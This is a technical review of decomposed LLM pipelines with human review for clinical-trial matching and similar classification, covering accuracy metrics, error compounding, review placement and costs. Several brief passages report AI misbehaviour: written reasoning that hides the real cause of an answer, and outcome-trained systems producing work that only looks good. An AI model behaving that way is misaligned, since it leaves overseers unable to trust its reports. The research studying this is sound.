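# Decomposed pipelines with human oversight for high-stakes text classification: design trade-offs and evidence

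## Splitting a judgement into steps, and the single-model alternative

Text classification means assigning a piece of writing to one of a fixed set of categories, such as "eligible" and "not eligible". The result sometimes has serious consequences, as when a hospital reads a patient's notes to decide whether the patient may enter a drug trial, or an official reads an account of persecution to decide whether to grant asylum. Organisations now give part of this reading to large language models, which are programs that are trained on very large amounts of text and follow instructions in ordinary language. They can use an end-to-end model, which goes from the text to the verdict with no separately correctable step in between, or a decomposed pipeline, which reaches the verdict through separate, readable sub-tasks. In a pipeline, a person can inspect and replace the output of each sub-task.

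Whether splitting a judgement into steps is worthwhile depends on whether it improves the model's answers, whether it helps people catch the remaining errors, and whether the gains justify the extra resources. A study can answer one of these questions without answering the other two.

### One patient, two designs

Clinical trials are a convenient example because their sponsors already write the eligibility rules as lists. The five criteria below come from n2c2, a 2018 benchmark that contains the notes of 288 diabetic patients. Wornow, Lozano and colleagues (2024) tested several language models on it in *Zero-Shot Clinical Trial Patient Matching with LLMs*. The example patient is invented. Her file contains a March clinic note with a haemoglobin A1c (a measure of average blood sugar) of 10.1%, a July discharge letter that records a heart attack and a prescription for aspirin to prevent another,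 and a September note with an A1c of 7.9% and calcium carbonate on the medication list. The trial accepts only patients who meet all five criteria.

In the end-to-end design, one prompt contains the notes, the criteria and the question. The model returns "not eligible", perhaps with a paragraph of explanation. A trial coordinator who doubts the verdict can overrule it or run the prompt again, but she has to check the notes to know whether she should.

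In the decomposed design, five prompts each hold the notes and one criterion. They produce this:

| Criterion | Model's answer | Evidence given |
|---|---|---|
| Any A1c value between 6.5% and 9.5% | Not met | 10.1%, March |
| Heart attack in the past six months | Met | Discharge letter, July |
| Aspirin to prevent a heart attack | Met | Discharge letter, July |
| Dietary supplement in the past two months | Met | Calcium carbonate, September |
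| Speaks English | Met | No note mentions another language |

The top row is wrong because the September value falls in the range. The coordinator changes that one answer, the rule runs again, and the verdict becomes "eligible". The mistake is realistic, since clinicians in a study by Wornow and colleagues listed outdated lab values, including A1c, among the most common errors in explanations by OpenAI's GPT-4.

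A sub-task is any step that runs on its own and leaves a readable output, such as searching for the relevant passages or answering one row of the table. A criterion is one condition that a text or case must meet, judged on its own. The aggregation rule is a fixed rule for turning the answers into one verdict. Here, all five criteria must be met, but other studies use different rules. When Wornow and colleagues fed the notes to the model one at a time, they counted a past operation as established if any note supported it, but for a recent heart attack they took the answer from the latest note in the time window. Syed, Hamidi and colleagues (2026), in *Translating evidence into practice*, gave each patient a total score and counted a score of 2 or more as a match.

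Some systems fall between the two designs. Wornow and colleagues also ran a single prompt that returned a separate answer for every criterion. A person can correct one of those answers and rerun the rule. But because the model writes all the answers in one response, one answer can influence the next, and nobody can use a better model for the aspirin question alone.

To score either design, researchers need a reference standard, the set of answers they treat as correct. It usually comes from experts, and experts disagree. The two who labelled n2c2 reached a kappa of 0.54, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. When clinicians later read GPT-4's explanations for decisions that were wrong according to the benchmark's labels, they judged 67% fully correct. Some of these apparent errors were probably mistakes in the labels or cases on which doctors reasonably differ. Syed and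 colleagues took more care than most. Two reviewers judged each patient independently, and the physician who had treated the patients settled disagreements.

### Where people can act

Before any case arrives, someone designs the steps by choosing the criteria, wording the definitions and setting the aggregation rule. This is also a form of human control, and it can matter more than anything that comes later. The n2c2 definitions are brief, so Wornow and colleagues rewrote several after looking at a few sample patients for each. In the new wording, they told the model to always count calcium carbonate as a supplement and to assume that a patient speaks English unless a note states otherwise. GPT-4's F1 score (explained below) rose from 0.85 to 0.93.

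In stage review, a person checks the output of each sub-task before the next step uses it. *Depth and Autonomy* (2025), a framework for social scientists who sort texts into themes, includes two such reviews. People merge the model's draft themes into a codebook before the model applies it, and revise the codebook after another model pass has proposed changes. Stage review can also be partial. In *Improving Patient Pre-screening for Clinical Trials* (2023), Den Hamer, Schoor and colleagues had a physician review only the criteria on which the model would have excluded a patient.

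In final review, a person checks the finished verdict, with or without seeing the intermediate answers. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Enabled Generative Pre-Trained Transformer 4 (GPT-4) Performance*, Unlu, Shin and colleagues (2024) describe a 13-question screening pipeline they built for a heart failure trial, and recommend that a clinician review its result before anyone approaches the patient. The weakness of final review is automation bias, people's tendency to accept machine answers they should have rejected, which the section on asylum decisions discusses.

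Escalation sends only selected cases to a person, usually the uncertain ones. In *When Models Disagree* (2026), a study of public comments, four models label each comment, then label it again with access to one another's labels. People review the comments on which the models still differ. This saves labour but misses errors that all four models share.

Many systems described as having a "human in the loop" have a person in only one of these positions once they are running. The phrase "is not a binary safeguard", as *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) puts it, because each position comes with different information and a different workload. For instance, Wornow and colleagues envisage a tool that flags promising patients for staff to check. Staff would catch patients the tool had wrongly flagged but would never see those it had wrongly passed over, which is the error den Hamer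 and colleagues placed their physician to catch.

### Why written reasoning is not a pipeline

Most current models can write out their reasoning before they answer, which is called chain of thought. A model that does this is still end-to-end, although its output looks like a pipeline because it goes through the A1c, the heart attack and the aspirin before concluding. No one can score the A1c reasoning separately on a thousand patients or replace it with the output of a better tool, and correcting it in the text does not change the verdict.

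A reviewer could edit the reasoning and have the model continue from the edited text. Lanham and colleagues tried something close to this in 2023. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), they cut the chain of reasoning short or inserted mistakes, and the answer often stayed the same. In those cases the answer did not depend on the written steps. The effect varied considerably between tasks.

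Other tests plant a hint, such as a suggested answer, and check whether the model's reasoning acknowledges using it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, did this with 12 reasoning models and 498 multiple-choice questions. When the hint changed the answer, the reasoning acknowledged it in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model. A cruder keyword count found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' private reasoning but only 28.6% of the answer text, which may be all a reviewer sees.

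The strength of this evidence is disputed. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and that a model may mention a hint in a final check even though the hint played no part in its reasoning. The tests also used multiple-choice questions, which are quite different from patient notes. Still, the tests are enough to show that a plausible explanation cannot replace a step that someone can test.

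A pipeline solves only part of this problem. The link from the five answers to the verdict is open to view, because a fixed rule makes it. Inside each answer the model is as opaque as before. Unlu and colleagues describe a patient whom their pipeline correctly identified as having heart failure against the treating doctor's own note, and concede that they cannot tell how GPT-4 arrived at it. (Concept bottleneck models, which the section on depression and intellectual disability covers, build a similar separation into a trained model.)

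### Measuring accuracy when positives are rare

Syed and colleagues screened 149 patients for one trial and compared the system's matches with the experts' decisions:

| | Experts: eligible | Experts: not eligible |
|---|---|---|
| System: eligible | 9 true positives (TP) | 3 false positives (FP) |
| System: not eligible | 2 false negatives (FN) | 135 true negatives (TN) |

The usual measures all come from these four counts.

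| Measure | Formula | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all cases | 96.6% |
| Sensitivity, or recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 81.8% |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | 97.8% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 75.0% |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0.78 |
| Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) | (TP×TN − FP×FN) / √[(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)] | 0.77 |

Sensitivity is the share of eligible patients the system finds, and specificity is the share of ineligible patients it correctly rejects. Precision is the share of its matches that are correct. F1 combines precision and sensitivity, and is high only when both are high. The MCC ranges from −1 to 1, where 0 is no better than chance.

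An accuracy of 96.6% tells us little here, because only 11 of the 149 patients were eligible and a system that rejected everyone would score 92.6%. For rarer conditions, careful assessment may be no more accurate than rejecting everyone. In the heart failure study, only 6 of 1,483 patients had a certain form of pulmonary hypertension. The study staff identified it with an MCC of 0.644 and an accuracy of 0.996, the same accuracy they would have achieved by answering "no" every time.

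F1 can also mislead, because it ignores true negatives. One n2c2 criterion requires that patients make their own medical decisions, and 83 of the 86 test patients met it. GPT-4 labelled all 86 as "met", which gave it an F1 of 0.98 for that label but a specificity of zero. Unlu and colleagues chose the MCC as their main measure because it uses all four counts. Any measure is still imprecise when the sample is small. With 11 eligible patients, the 95% confidence interval around the 81.8% sensitivity runs from 52.3% to 94.9%.

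### What a fair comparison holds constant

If a pipeline outscores an end-to-end model, the improvement can be attributed to splitting the judgement only if both used the same underlying model, text, computing budget and amount of human time, and few studies match all four.

Bohacek and Bravansky (2024), in *When XGBoost Outperforms GPT-4 on Text Classification*, compared two ways of rating the trustworthiness of Czech news articles. The first used six small models, one per feature, and a seventh that combined their outputs. The second used GPT-4, which listed the features and gave a verdict in one pass. The F1 score was 0.533 for the small models and 0.531 for GPT-4. This result can help someone choose between the two systems, but it doesn't show whether splitting the judgement improves accuracy, because the small models had training examples for the task and GPT-4 had none.

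The text that each step receives can greatly affect accuracy. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Decomposition Tax*, ran multi-stage pipelines on mathematics problems and varied only whether the later stages could still read the original problem or just the previous stage's output. One model, Google's gemma-3-12B, solved 55.5% of the problems when later stages could read the original and 15.0% when they could not. It solved 79.5% in a single call. The losses were largest where a stage reduced the problem to a list of quantities. Judging patient notes is a different task, but the same risk applies to any pipeline in which a later step reads a summary.

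Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give the general argument. Let Y be the right answer, C the full text and M a message that some step writes after reading C. M cannot carry more information about Y than C does, or I(Y;C) ≥ I(Y;M), so the best possible reader of M makes at least as many errors as the best possible reader of C. Real models lose track of long or cluttered texts, and when they do, the inequality no longer determines which design performs better. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, expect splitting to perform better once the burden of a long context exceeds the loss at each handover, which they put at a depth of 10 on their bookkeeping task. In the five-criterion example, every prompt includes all the notes, so the handover loss occurs only at the aggregation rule, which receives five answers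 and nothing else about the patient.

Comparisons between pipelines and single models most often go wrong by failing to match computing budgets. Several calls use more computation than one, and a single model can also improve by answering several times and taking a majority vote. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, re-examined nine studies of systems in which models read one another's output. Of 123 comparisons in which such a system had beaten a single run, 53 showed no gain against a single model with repeated sampling. He sensibly proposes crediting a gain only when the system beats an alternative with at least as many resources, and ruling one out only when it fails to beat an alternative with no more.

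In Wornow and colleagues' trial-matching study, asking GPT-4 about one criterion at a time instead of all 13 together raised overall F1 from 0.90 to 0.92 on the same notes. It also raised the cost for 86 patients from about $75 to $781. They did not report results for ten runs of the cheaper prompt followed by a vote, which would have cost about the same. A prompt that kept the criteria together but took the notes one by one scored 0.93 and cost $133.

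Human time gets the least attention of the four. The fair comparison for a pipeline with ten minutes of stage review per patient is an end-to-end model whose verdicts get ten minutes of final review. The comparison should also include set-up time. Syed and colleagues estimate that manual screening takes about 20 minutes per patient and that setting up their system takes roughly four hours.

### The claims on each side

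Advocates of splitting argue that separate questions improve accuracy by stopping a model from taking shortcuts. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of TikTok comments, a model given a single broad prompt tended to apply the label "anti" wherever words about immigration appeared with a negative tone. Two narrower questions brought the model's rate of "anti" labels closer to the human rate in 17 of 22 topic groups. The argument for a single model is that it can use anything in the text that bears on the verdict. Saito, Kishimoto and colleagues favour splitting in particle physics, but in *Event Classification with Multi-step Machine Learning* (2021) they grant that the end-to-end approach usually gives the best accuracy. *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (2025) notes that a fixed list of steps cannot adapt to an unusual case. Errors in separate steps can also add up, as calculated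 in the next section.

One argument for splitting a judgement into steps is that people can read the steps, find a mistake, fix it where it occurs and apply their knowledge of the field. Saito and colleagues make a version of this argument and add that a good step can be reused in another task. The argument is plausible, but people may not check the steps even when they can, and only a study with reviewers can show whether they catch more mistakes.

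Thirteen prompts cost more than one, but an early step that discards text can save money. *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* (2025) describes a pipeline for court decisions that filters out as much as 85% of the non-argumentative text before its larger model reads the rest. Staff time is harder to predict. Thirteen answers take longer to check than one verdict, unless the evidence beside each answer means the coordinator doesn't have to read the notes.

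## How errors and costs add up across steps

### When every criterion must be met

A pipeline can judge each criterion well and still get many verdicts wrong. Suppose a trial has 13 criteria, as many as there are questions in the heart failure study, and a model judges each one correctly 98% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that a truly eligible patient passes all 13 is

0.98¹³ ≈ 0.77

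The pipeline rejects almost a quarter of eligible patients. To accept 95% of them, it would have to judge each criterion correctly 99.6% of the time.

Errors in the other direction are much rarer. A patient who fails one criterion is accepted only if the model misjudges that criterion and judges the other 12 correctly, which has a probability of 0.02 × 0.98¹² ≈ 0.016. So a model that errs equally often in both directions on each criterion gives final verdicts with 77% sensitivity and at least 98% specificity. The aggregation rule causes this imbalance, and a different rule can reverse it. If a post is banned for breaking any one of 13 rules, a model with the same error rate wrongly flags 23% of harmless posts and misses fewer than 2% of harmful ones.

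Multiplying the steps' accuracies also works for steps that run one after another, as long as each accuracy is measured on correct input. The product is then a lower bound on the accuracy of the verdict, because a later step sometimes recovers from an earlier mistake. Recovery is easier when later steps can still read the original text. Bu and colleagues varied this access in their mathematics pipelines.

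Errors are seldom independent. A contradictory or badly scanned file tends to produce several wrong answers. Suppose 10% of files are like this, and the model judges 89% of criteria correctly in them and 99% in the rest. Average accuracy is still 98%, but 81% of eligible patients now pass, because the errors are concentrated in fewer patients. The share would be 98% if each patient's 13 answers were either all right or all wrong, and 74% if no patient had more than one error.

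When one answer is used to check another, correlated errors make the check less effective. If two judgements are each wrong 2% of the time, both are wrong in 0.04% of cases when their errors are independent, but in 2% of cases when they share all their mistakes. Gandhi and Strubell (2026), in *Task Decomposition for Efficient Annotation*, warn that models can agree simply because their training data is similar.

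### What a reviewer adds

Let a be the share of answers that are correct before review. A reviewer corrects a share c of the wrong answers and wrongly overturns a share f of the right ones. Accuracy after review is

a′ = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)c

Researchers use the same formula for models that revise their own answers. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) splits self-correction into keeping right answers (1 − f) and fixing wrong ones (c).

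Take c = 0.8 and f = 0.01. Stage review raises the accuracy of each answer from 0.98 to 0.9862, and the share of eligible patients who pass from 0.77 to 0.9862¹³ ≈ 0.83. Now suppose the reviewer sees only the finished verdict and still overturns 1% of right ones. To match stage review, the catch rate c has to satisfy

0.769 × 0.99 + 0.231c = 0.835

which gives c ≈ 0.32. For eligible patients, then, catching 80% of the errors in single answers achieves no more than catching 32% of the errors in whole verdicts, and it takes 13 times as many checks. At these rates, stage review pays only if people catch errors in small steps far more often than they catch them in whole verdicts.

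Most of this handicap comes from f. A reviewer who checks 13 right answers has a 12% chance of spoiling at least one. If f were zero, stage review would get 95% of eligible patients through, and final review would need a catch rate of 0.78 to match it. In general, review improves accuracy only when

f < c(1 − a)/a

For a single criterion, the limit is 0.8 × 0.02/0.98 ≈ 0.016, so a reviewer who catches 80% of errors but overturns 2% of correct answers introduces more errors than they fix. For the whole verdict, with c = 0.32, the limit is almost 0.1. The limit falls as the initial answers become more accurate, so the reviewer has to be more careful.

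Repeating the review helps only a little. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) applies the formula repeatedly, with c and f held constant, and derives an upper bound on accuracy. Accuracy settles where a′ equals a, at c/(c + f), which is 0.988 here. Even if every criterion were reviewed indefinitely, only 85% of eligible patients would get through.

Den Hamer and colleagues' arrangement avoids much of the problem by having a physician review only the answers that would exclude a patient. If the patient is eligible, all of these answers are wrong, so the physician cannot change a correct answer to a wrong one, and 95% of eligible patients pass. However, the physician also reviews correct exclusions and reverses 1% of them. The chance of admitting a patient who fails one criterion rises from 1.6% to 2.8%.

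These results depend on assumed values of c and f. The section on asylum decisions reports measured catch rates, and other research suggests that c varies with the conditions of the review. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answered 122 questions on which a model had low confidence. Seeing the model's two leading answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model got right. On questions it got wrong, the gain was 5.3 points and not statistically significant. Another form of help, built around sub-tasks, did no better on those questions.

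Catch rates may also fall as errors become rarer. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites evidence that human inspectors miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, and concludes that checking very accurate output can become more expensive. This is a problem for stage review, because in the example only one in 50 of the answers a reviewer checks is wrong.

How much a reviewer trusts the drafts also matters. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) used a language model as the reviewer and told it that 3% of drafts contained errors, when the true rate was 30%. It looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews. When told the true rate, it looked something up every time. Across the experiment, it corrected the error in all 20 reviews where it looked up a line that exposed it, and all 16 errors that escaped came from reviews where it had not looked up such a line. People may behave differently, but the result suggests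 asking reviewers to open the evidence before they approve an answer.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) provides some support for stage review. It studied debt cases in which the court may rule for the creditor because the defendant has not responded. People checked 204 cases one legal requirement at a time. An assistant that cited evidence for each requirement raised their accuracy by 5.3 points and cut review time by 24% to 34%. But people checked each requirement separately both with and without the assistant, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have done if they had reviewed a whole verdict at once.

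### Why counting votes can mislead

A poor aggregation rule can produce bad verdicts even when every step is accurate. Many pipelines take several sources about a case, check whether each supports a label, and accept the label if enough do. Wu (2026), in *Split the Labor*, shows that this rule becomes laxer as the number of sources grows.

Let α be the chance that a source asserts the label when it is true, β the chance that it does so when it is false, and π the probability of the label before anyone reads anything. If k of n sources assert the label, and the sources are independent once the truth is fixed, then

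logit P = logit π + k·log(α/β) + (n − k)·log((1 − α)/(1 − β))

Here logit p means log(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. In Wu's example α is 0.9, β is 0.2 and π is 0.2. Each assertion adds 1.50 to the log-odds, and each source that makes no assertion subtracts 2.08.

| Sources read | Sources asserting the label | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | −1.39 + 3.01 − 2.08 = −0.46 | 0.39 |
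| 6 | 2 | −1.39 + 3.01 − 8.32 = −6.70 | 0.001 |

Both rows have two votes, but their probabilities differ by a factor of about 300. With six sources, four could have asserted the label and did not, which is strong evidence against it. A rule that accepts any label with two votes discards that evidence. The problem gets worse as the reader becomes more reliable, because a reliable reader's failure to assert a label is stronger evidence against it.

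Vote counting causes no drift when every case has the same number of sources, as with a fixed list of 13 criteria, or when a source's failure to mention something isn't evidence either way. Wornow and colleagues' rule for past operations, which requires only one supporting note, comes close to meeting the second condition, since most notes would not mention an old operation. But under this rule, a false finding becomes more likely as the number of notes grows. If the model wrongly finds an operation in 2% of notes, a patient with 25 notes has a 40% chance of at least one false finding.

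Wu's proposed fix is to estimate α and β from labelled cases for each class of source, add up the log terms, and compare the resulting probability with a fixed threshold. Sources with a common origin should count for less, for instance when clinicians copy the same paragraph from note to note. Wu multiplies the evidence from a group of m such sources by 1/(1 + ρ(m − 1)), where ρ is the correlation between them. Five copies with a ρ of 0.5 then count as about 1.7 sources.

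Wu derived this method but has not deployed it. The running system still adds up hand-set weights, so its results are evidence only about whether to read sources separately. On 33 test cases, separate reading (with a fallback to the most common label) had a precision of 0.77 and a recall of 0.55, compared with 0.65 and 0.61 for a single prompt containing everything. The average F1 per case was 0.614 for both. The sample is too small to rank the two designs, and the results show no sign of an overall gain in accuracy.

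Wu considers splitting worthwhile when the number of sources varies from case to case, their reliability differs enough for weighting to change decisions, someone is required to trace each verdict to its sources, and a wrong answer is worse than no answer. When sources are few, similar and uncontested, Wu recommends putting them all in one prompt. Patient files plausibly meet all four conditions for splitting, but a single social media post usually doesn't.

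### What a verdict costs

The expected cost of a case has three parts: model calls, human time and errors.

Cost = N·p + t·w + π(1 − sensitivity)·L₁ + (1 − π)(1 − specificity)·L₂

The pipeline makes N model calls at a price of p each. The reviewer spends t minutes at a wage of w per minute, and π is the share of cases that are truly positive. L₁ is the cost of missing a positive case, and L₂ is the cost of wrongly accepting a negative one. Set-up costs, divided by the number of cases, are additional.

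The table applies the earlier assumptions to 1,000 patients, of whom 100 are eligible and 900 fail exactly one criterion. Reviewers catch 80% of errors in single answers but only 32% of errors in whole verdicts, and they overturn 1% of correct answers and verdicts.

| Human review | Checks | Eligible patients missed | Ineligible patients accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 23 | 14 |
| Every answer | 13,000 | 17 | 11 |
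| Only answers that would exclude | about 1,100 | 5 | 26 |
| Only the verdict | 1,000 | 17 | 18 |

If checking one answer takes a minute and a minute of review costs $1, reviewing every answer costs $13,000 and prevents about ten errors, or roughly $1,300 per error. Reviewing only the exclusions costs about $1,100. It prevents 18 eligible patients from being wrongly excluded but lets in 11 more ineligible ones. That is good value for a trial whose staff will examine every accepted patient anyway, but it cannot be worthwhile if accepting an ineligible patient is more than about 1.6 times as bad as wrongly excluding an eligible one.

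Final review needs the fewest checks, but each check may take much longer. If the reviewer has to read the notes from scratch, reviewing 1,000 verdicts at Syed and colleagues' figure of 20 minutes per patient costs $20,000.

Model calls are now often a small part of the total cost. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, tested 22 models on 18 labelling tasks in September 2026. The models with metered prices cost between $0.027 and $7.90 per 1,000 texts. The cheapest of these was Jev, a commercial model that returns a choice and a confidence score instead of prose.

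They also priced a version that keeps Jev's label when its confidence is at least 0.9 and has people label the rest. This costs $31 per 1,000 items if each human check costs $0.05, and $625 if each costs $1. Having people label every item would cost $50 and $1,000. Because the machine labels cost almost nothing, these figures imply that people still labeled about 62% of the items, which is consistent with the median task, where Jev's label was kept for 37.6% of items.

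The accuracy of this arrangement, 0.944 on the median task, rests on the assumption that people never make mistakes. If they were right 90% of the time, it would fall to about 0.88. Nobody checks the items Jev keeps, and on the median task 18.5% of those were wrong. The confidence score failed badly on one task, rating empathy in peer-support conversations. Jev was at least 90% confident about 78% of the items there and right about only 38% of those. Anyone who plans to escalate by confidence should first test the scores on labelled examples of the same task. (The section on content moderation covers systems that learn what to escalate.)

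Raising the threshold to 0.95 increases the human share to about 74% and the accuracy to 0.972. At $0.25 per check, this adds $28 per 1,000 items and prevents about 28 errors, or about a dollar per error. The change is worthwhile if an error costs more than that. A misread comment in a large survey may cost less, but an error about a trial place or an asylum claim plainly costs more.

Overall accuracy is a poor guide to how much human review a system will need. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of the first system's work and 29.6% of the second's. A likely explanation is that the second system was better at signalling which of its answers were wrong.

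How many errors reviewers correct can matter as much as how many the AI detects. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates the review of food benefit payments in the United States. When reviewers corrected 60% rather than 80% of the real errors flagged by the AI, a combination of AI-guided and ordinary review met the error target in 24 jurisdictions. When reviewers still corrected 80% but the AI detected fewer errors, the combination met the target in 25. Ordinary review could still find errors that the AI had missed, but flagged cases were not reviewed again, and failed corrections still took up staff time.

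The cost formula also shows when to drop review altogether. If we ignore correct answers that reviewers wrongly overturn, a check saves money only when the error rate is above R/(c·L), where R is the cost of the check, c is the share of errors it catches and L is the cost of an error. With a $1 check, a catch rate of 0.8 and a $100 error, the break-even rate is 1.25%. *Counting the Bandages* recommends skipping review only after an audit finds no errors in about 3 divided by the break-even rate items, which is 240 in this example. That result gives roughly 95% confidence that the true error rate is below the break-even rate.

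### When extra steps cost more than they return

In *The Coordination Tax and the Heterogeneity Dividend*, Zettl and Gosmar (2026) compared one call to a strong model, Claude Opus 5.5, with a pipeline in which the same model acted as planner, coder and reviewer in turn. Across 135 programming tasks, the pipeline cost 3.22 times as much, took 3.24 times as long and solved no more tasks.

A pipeline can also save money by giving some steps to a cheaper model. Let v be the amount of text the pipeline generates relative to a single call, s the share that the cheap model writes, and r the cheap model's price as a fraction of the strong model's. If generated text dominates the cost, the pipeline is cheaper when

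v[(1 − s) + s·r] < 1, or s > (v − 1)/(v(1 − r))

Once v reaches 1/r, the pipeline cannot save money, however the work is divided between the models. For example, using a model at half the price saves nothing if the pipeline generates at least twice as much text.

Zettl and Gosmar then gave the planning and reviewing to Claude Haiku 5.5, at one fortieth of the price. Using the value of v from the all-Opus pipeline, they could expect to break even if Haiku wrote 68% of the text. Haiku wrote 74%, but the pipeline still cost 1.27 times as much as the single call and solved 8.1 percentage points fewer tasks. Haiku reasoned at greater length than Opus, which raised v from 2.95 to 4.10 and the break-even share to 78%. The formula is therefore useful for planning only if v comes from a trial run with the models that will be used.

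These were programming tasks, where most of the cost comes from generating output. In patient screening, most of it comes from processing input, because each of the 13 prompts contains all the notes. Thirteen calls to a cheap model therefore cost less than one call to a strong model only if the cheap model's price is less than 1/13 of the strong model's. Thirteen Haiku calls would cost about a third as much as one Opus call. But if the cheaper model judged each criterion correctly 97% of the time instead of 98%, the share of eligible patients who pass would fall from 77% to 67%.

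Gandhi and Strubell address the same question for annotation, where people or models mark up texts. They model a task's effort as a weighted sum of the text to read, the labels to consider, the number of possible answers and the number of new things to identify. Splitting a task helps when it lowers this total, typically because one step finds the relevant items and later steps describe them. In their earlier timing experiments, marking the mentions of people and things in a text was almost twice as fast as marking them and also working out which ones referred to the same entity. Splitting fails when annotators have to reread the same material too often or when errors in early steps carry into later ones.

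Gandhi and Strubell's model is less favourable to splitting a classification into many yes-or-no questions, because that adds reading without narrowing the task much. They cite a case in which a classifier that ran once per label cost more and performed worse than one that considered all the labels together. The comparison is imperfect because trial criteria are separate questions, not competing labels. They also acknowledge that the model leaves out any benefit from replacing a vague label with clearer parts. That benefit is much of the reason for using criteria.

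When splitting a task is worthwhile, they recommend testing every available annotator, human or machine, on each sub-task and choosing the cheapest that is good enough. The strongest annotator should take the step that identifies the items, since mistakes there affect every later step. They do not determine how much splitting reduces the work of checking the results.

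## Ought's programs for reading medical papers

Weighing the effort of review against the harm from errors requires someone who can tell a right verdict from a wrong one. AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, became interested in splitting tasks into parts because they expected that, for some tasks, nobody would be able to make that distinction.

### Supervising the process

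The research organisation Ought, which built the AI research assistant Elicit, argued in *The spectrum* (2022) for supervising a system's process instead of its outcomes. Developers usually supervise outcomes by scoring a system's final output and adjusting the system until the scores rise. This is hard to do for a thirty-year forecast, because the result arrives too late to learn from. It may also be dangerous, because the easiest way for a capable system to get a high score may be to produce work that only looks good. Under Ought's proposal, people would divide a task into steps they understand and judge each step by whether it does its own job.

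Ought conceded that end-to-end training could almost always do better on any single metric, and that it had already displaced more structured systems in computer vision and language processing. It hoped that people would still choose decomposed systems for the most important uses if they were good enough. The opposite is also plausible, because human supervision is scarce and might be better used to define the desired outcome more carefully than to refine every step.

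Most reinforcement learning (training by reward) for reasoning tasks still rewards only the outcome, according to *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026). *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) provides some support for Ought's concern about this. When models were trained to judge answers and rewarded only for their verdicts, they could agree more with people's decisions while their reasons moved further from people's reasons. But human labels for individual steps are expensive. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) trained a model to check steps using only labels for final outcomes, which saves labour but means that no person supervises the steps.

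### Finding the placebo

*Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach et al., 2023) describes how Ought improved its own programs that split a task into steps. One program read a report of a randomised controlled trial, determined whether the trial had used a placebo, and described the placebo. In the first version, a ranking model picked the paragraph most relevant to the question, and OpenAI's text-davinci-002 answered from that paragraph alone.

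The developers ran the program on papers for which they had the right answers, then used the trace, a record of each step's inputs and outputs, to see whether the ranking model had picked the wrong paragraph or the language model had misread the right one. The first version misclassified 14 trials, all of which did have a placebo, and each time the ranking model had picked the wrong paragraph. In one vitamin C trial, it picked a paragraph of results that mentioned "the placebo group", while another paragraph described the placebo as dextrose in water.

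The developers then rewrote the failing step. The new program had two branches:

- The first listed the trial's arms (the groups that receive different treatments), asked whether any looked like a placebo group, and asked whether participants could tell which arm they were in.
- The second asked of every paragraph whether the trial used a placebo. It returned "no" if any paragraph indicated that there was none, and otherwise "yes" if any paragraph indicated one.

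To describe the placebo, the program compared paragraphs in pairs, ranked them, and answered from several of the best.

The trace also showed that the second branch produced almost all of the improvement. In a published example, the placebo and the antibiotic azithromycin came in identical bottles, but the first branch's output said that participants could tell the two apart, and it returned "unclear". The second branch returned "yes", so the verdict was right, and someone who saw only the verdict would have had no reason to look for the mistake.

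The second task was to identify the experiments in a paper, the arms of each experiment, and the adherence in each arm, meaning how well participants kept to the treatment. The ranking step again caused most of the errors. The developers replaced it with a test of how likely the language model was to reply "not mentioned" after reading each paragraph, and kept every paragraph for which that reply was unlikely. They also added worked examples to the prompt. The third task, answering questions about language-processing papers, reused these steps.

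| Task | Test cases | First version | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was there a placebo? | 48 | 71% | 98% |
| Describe the placebo | 20 | 25% | 65% |
| Name the experiments | 50 | 40% | 70% |
| Name the arms | 50 | 55% | 86% |
| Describe adherence | 135 | 53% | 70% |
| Questions about language-processing papers | 100 | 38% | 69% |

### How much of the gain came from splitting

These gains are large, but they are over a first version that was already a simple pipeline. The closest thing to an end-to-end model was a single prompt containing as much of the paper as would fit, which scored 69% on classification and 30% on description. However, text-davinci-002 could handle only 4,096 tokens (about 3,000 words), including its answer, so the prompt left out much of any longer paper.

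A much simpler keyword search, which looked for phrases such as "open-label" and then for "placebo", scored 94% on classification, getting only two fewer trials right than the final program. But it described just 10% of placebos correctly, so the language model was much more useful for that part of the task.

On adherence, the new selection method raised accuracy from 53% to 61%, and the worked examples raised it to 70%. Neither change split the task further. When the developers instead added a third step, either to discard redundant paragraphs or to add missing context to them, accuracy fell to 54%. The initial 53% was also low. Only 56 of the 135 arms had any adherence information, so always answering "not mentioned" would have scored 59%. The final program wrongly answered "not mentioned" less often (18 times, down from 51) but more often reported adherence where the paper gave none (12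 times, up from 6).

The first version was Elicit's general-purpose method, while the developers tuned the final program on failures they had seen. They report the final scores on held-out papers, but the error counts in their diagnosis exactly match those on the test. If those errors guided the redesign, the test was not fully independent. The third task is the best evidence that the improvements carry over, because the developers did not redesign the steps for it, although they supplied examples from the new dataset. The placebo descriptions are the weakest evidence because the 95% confidence interval for 13 correct out of 20 is wide, from about 43% to 82%.

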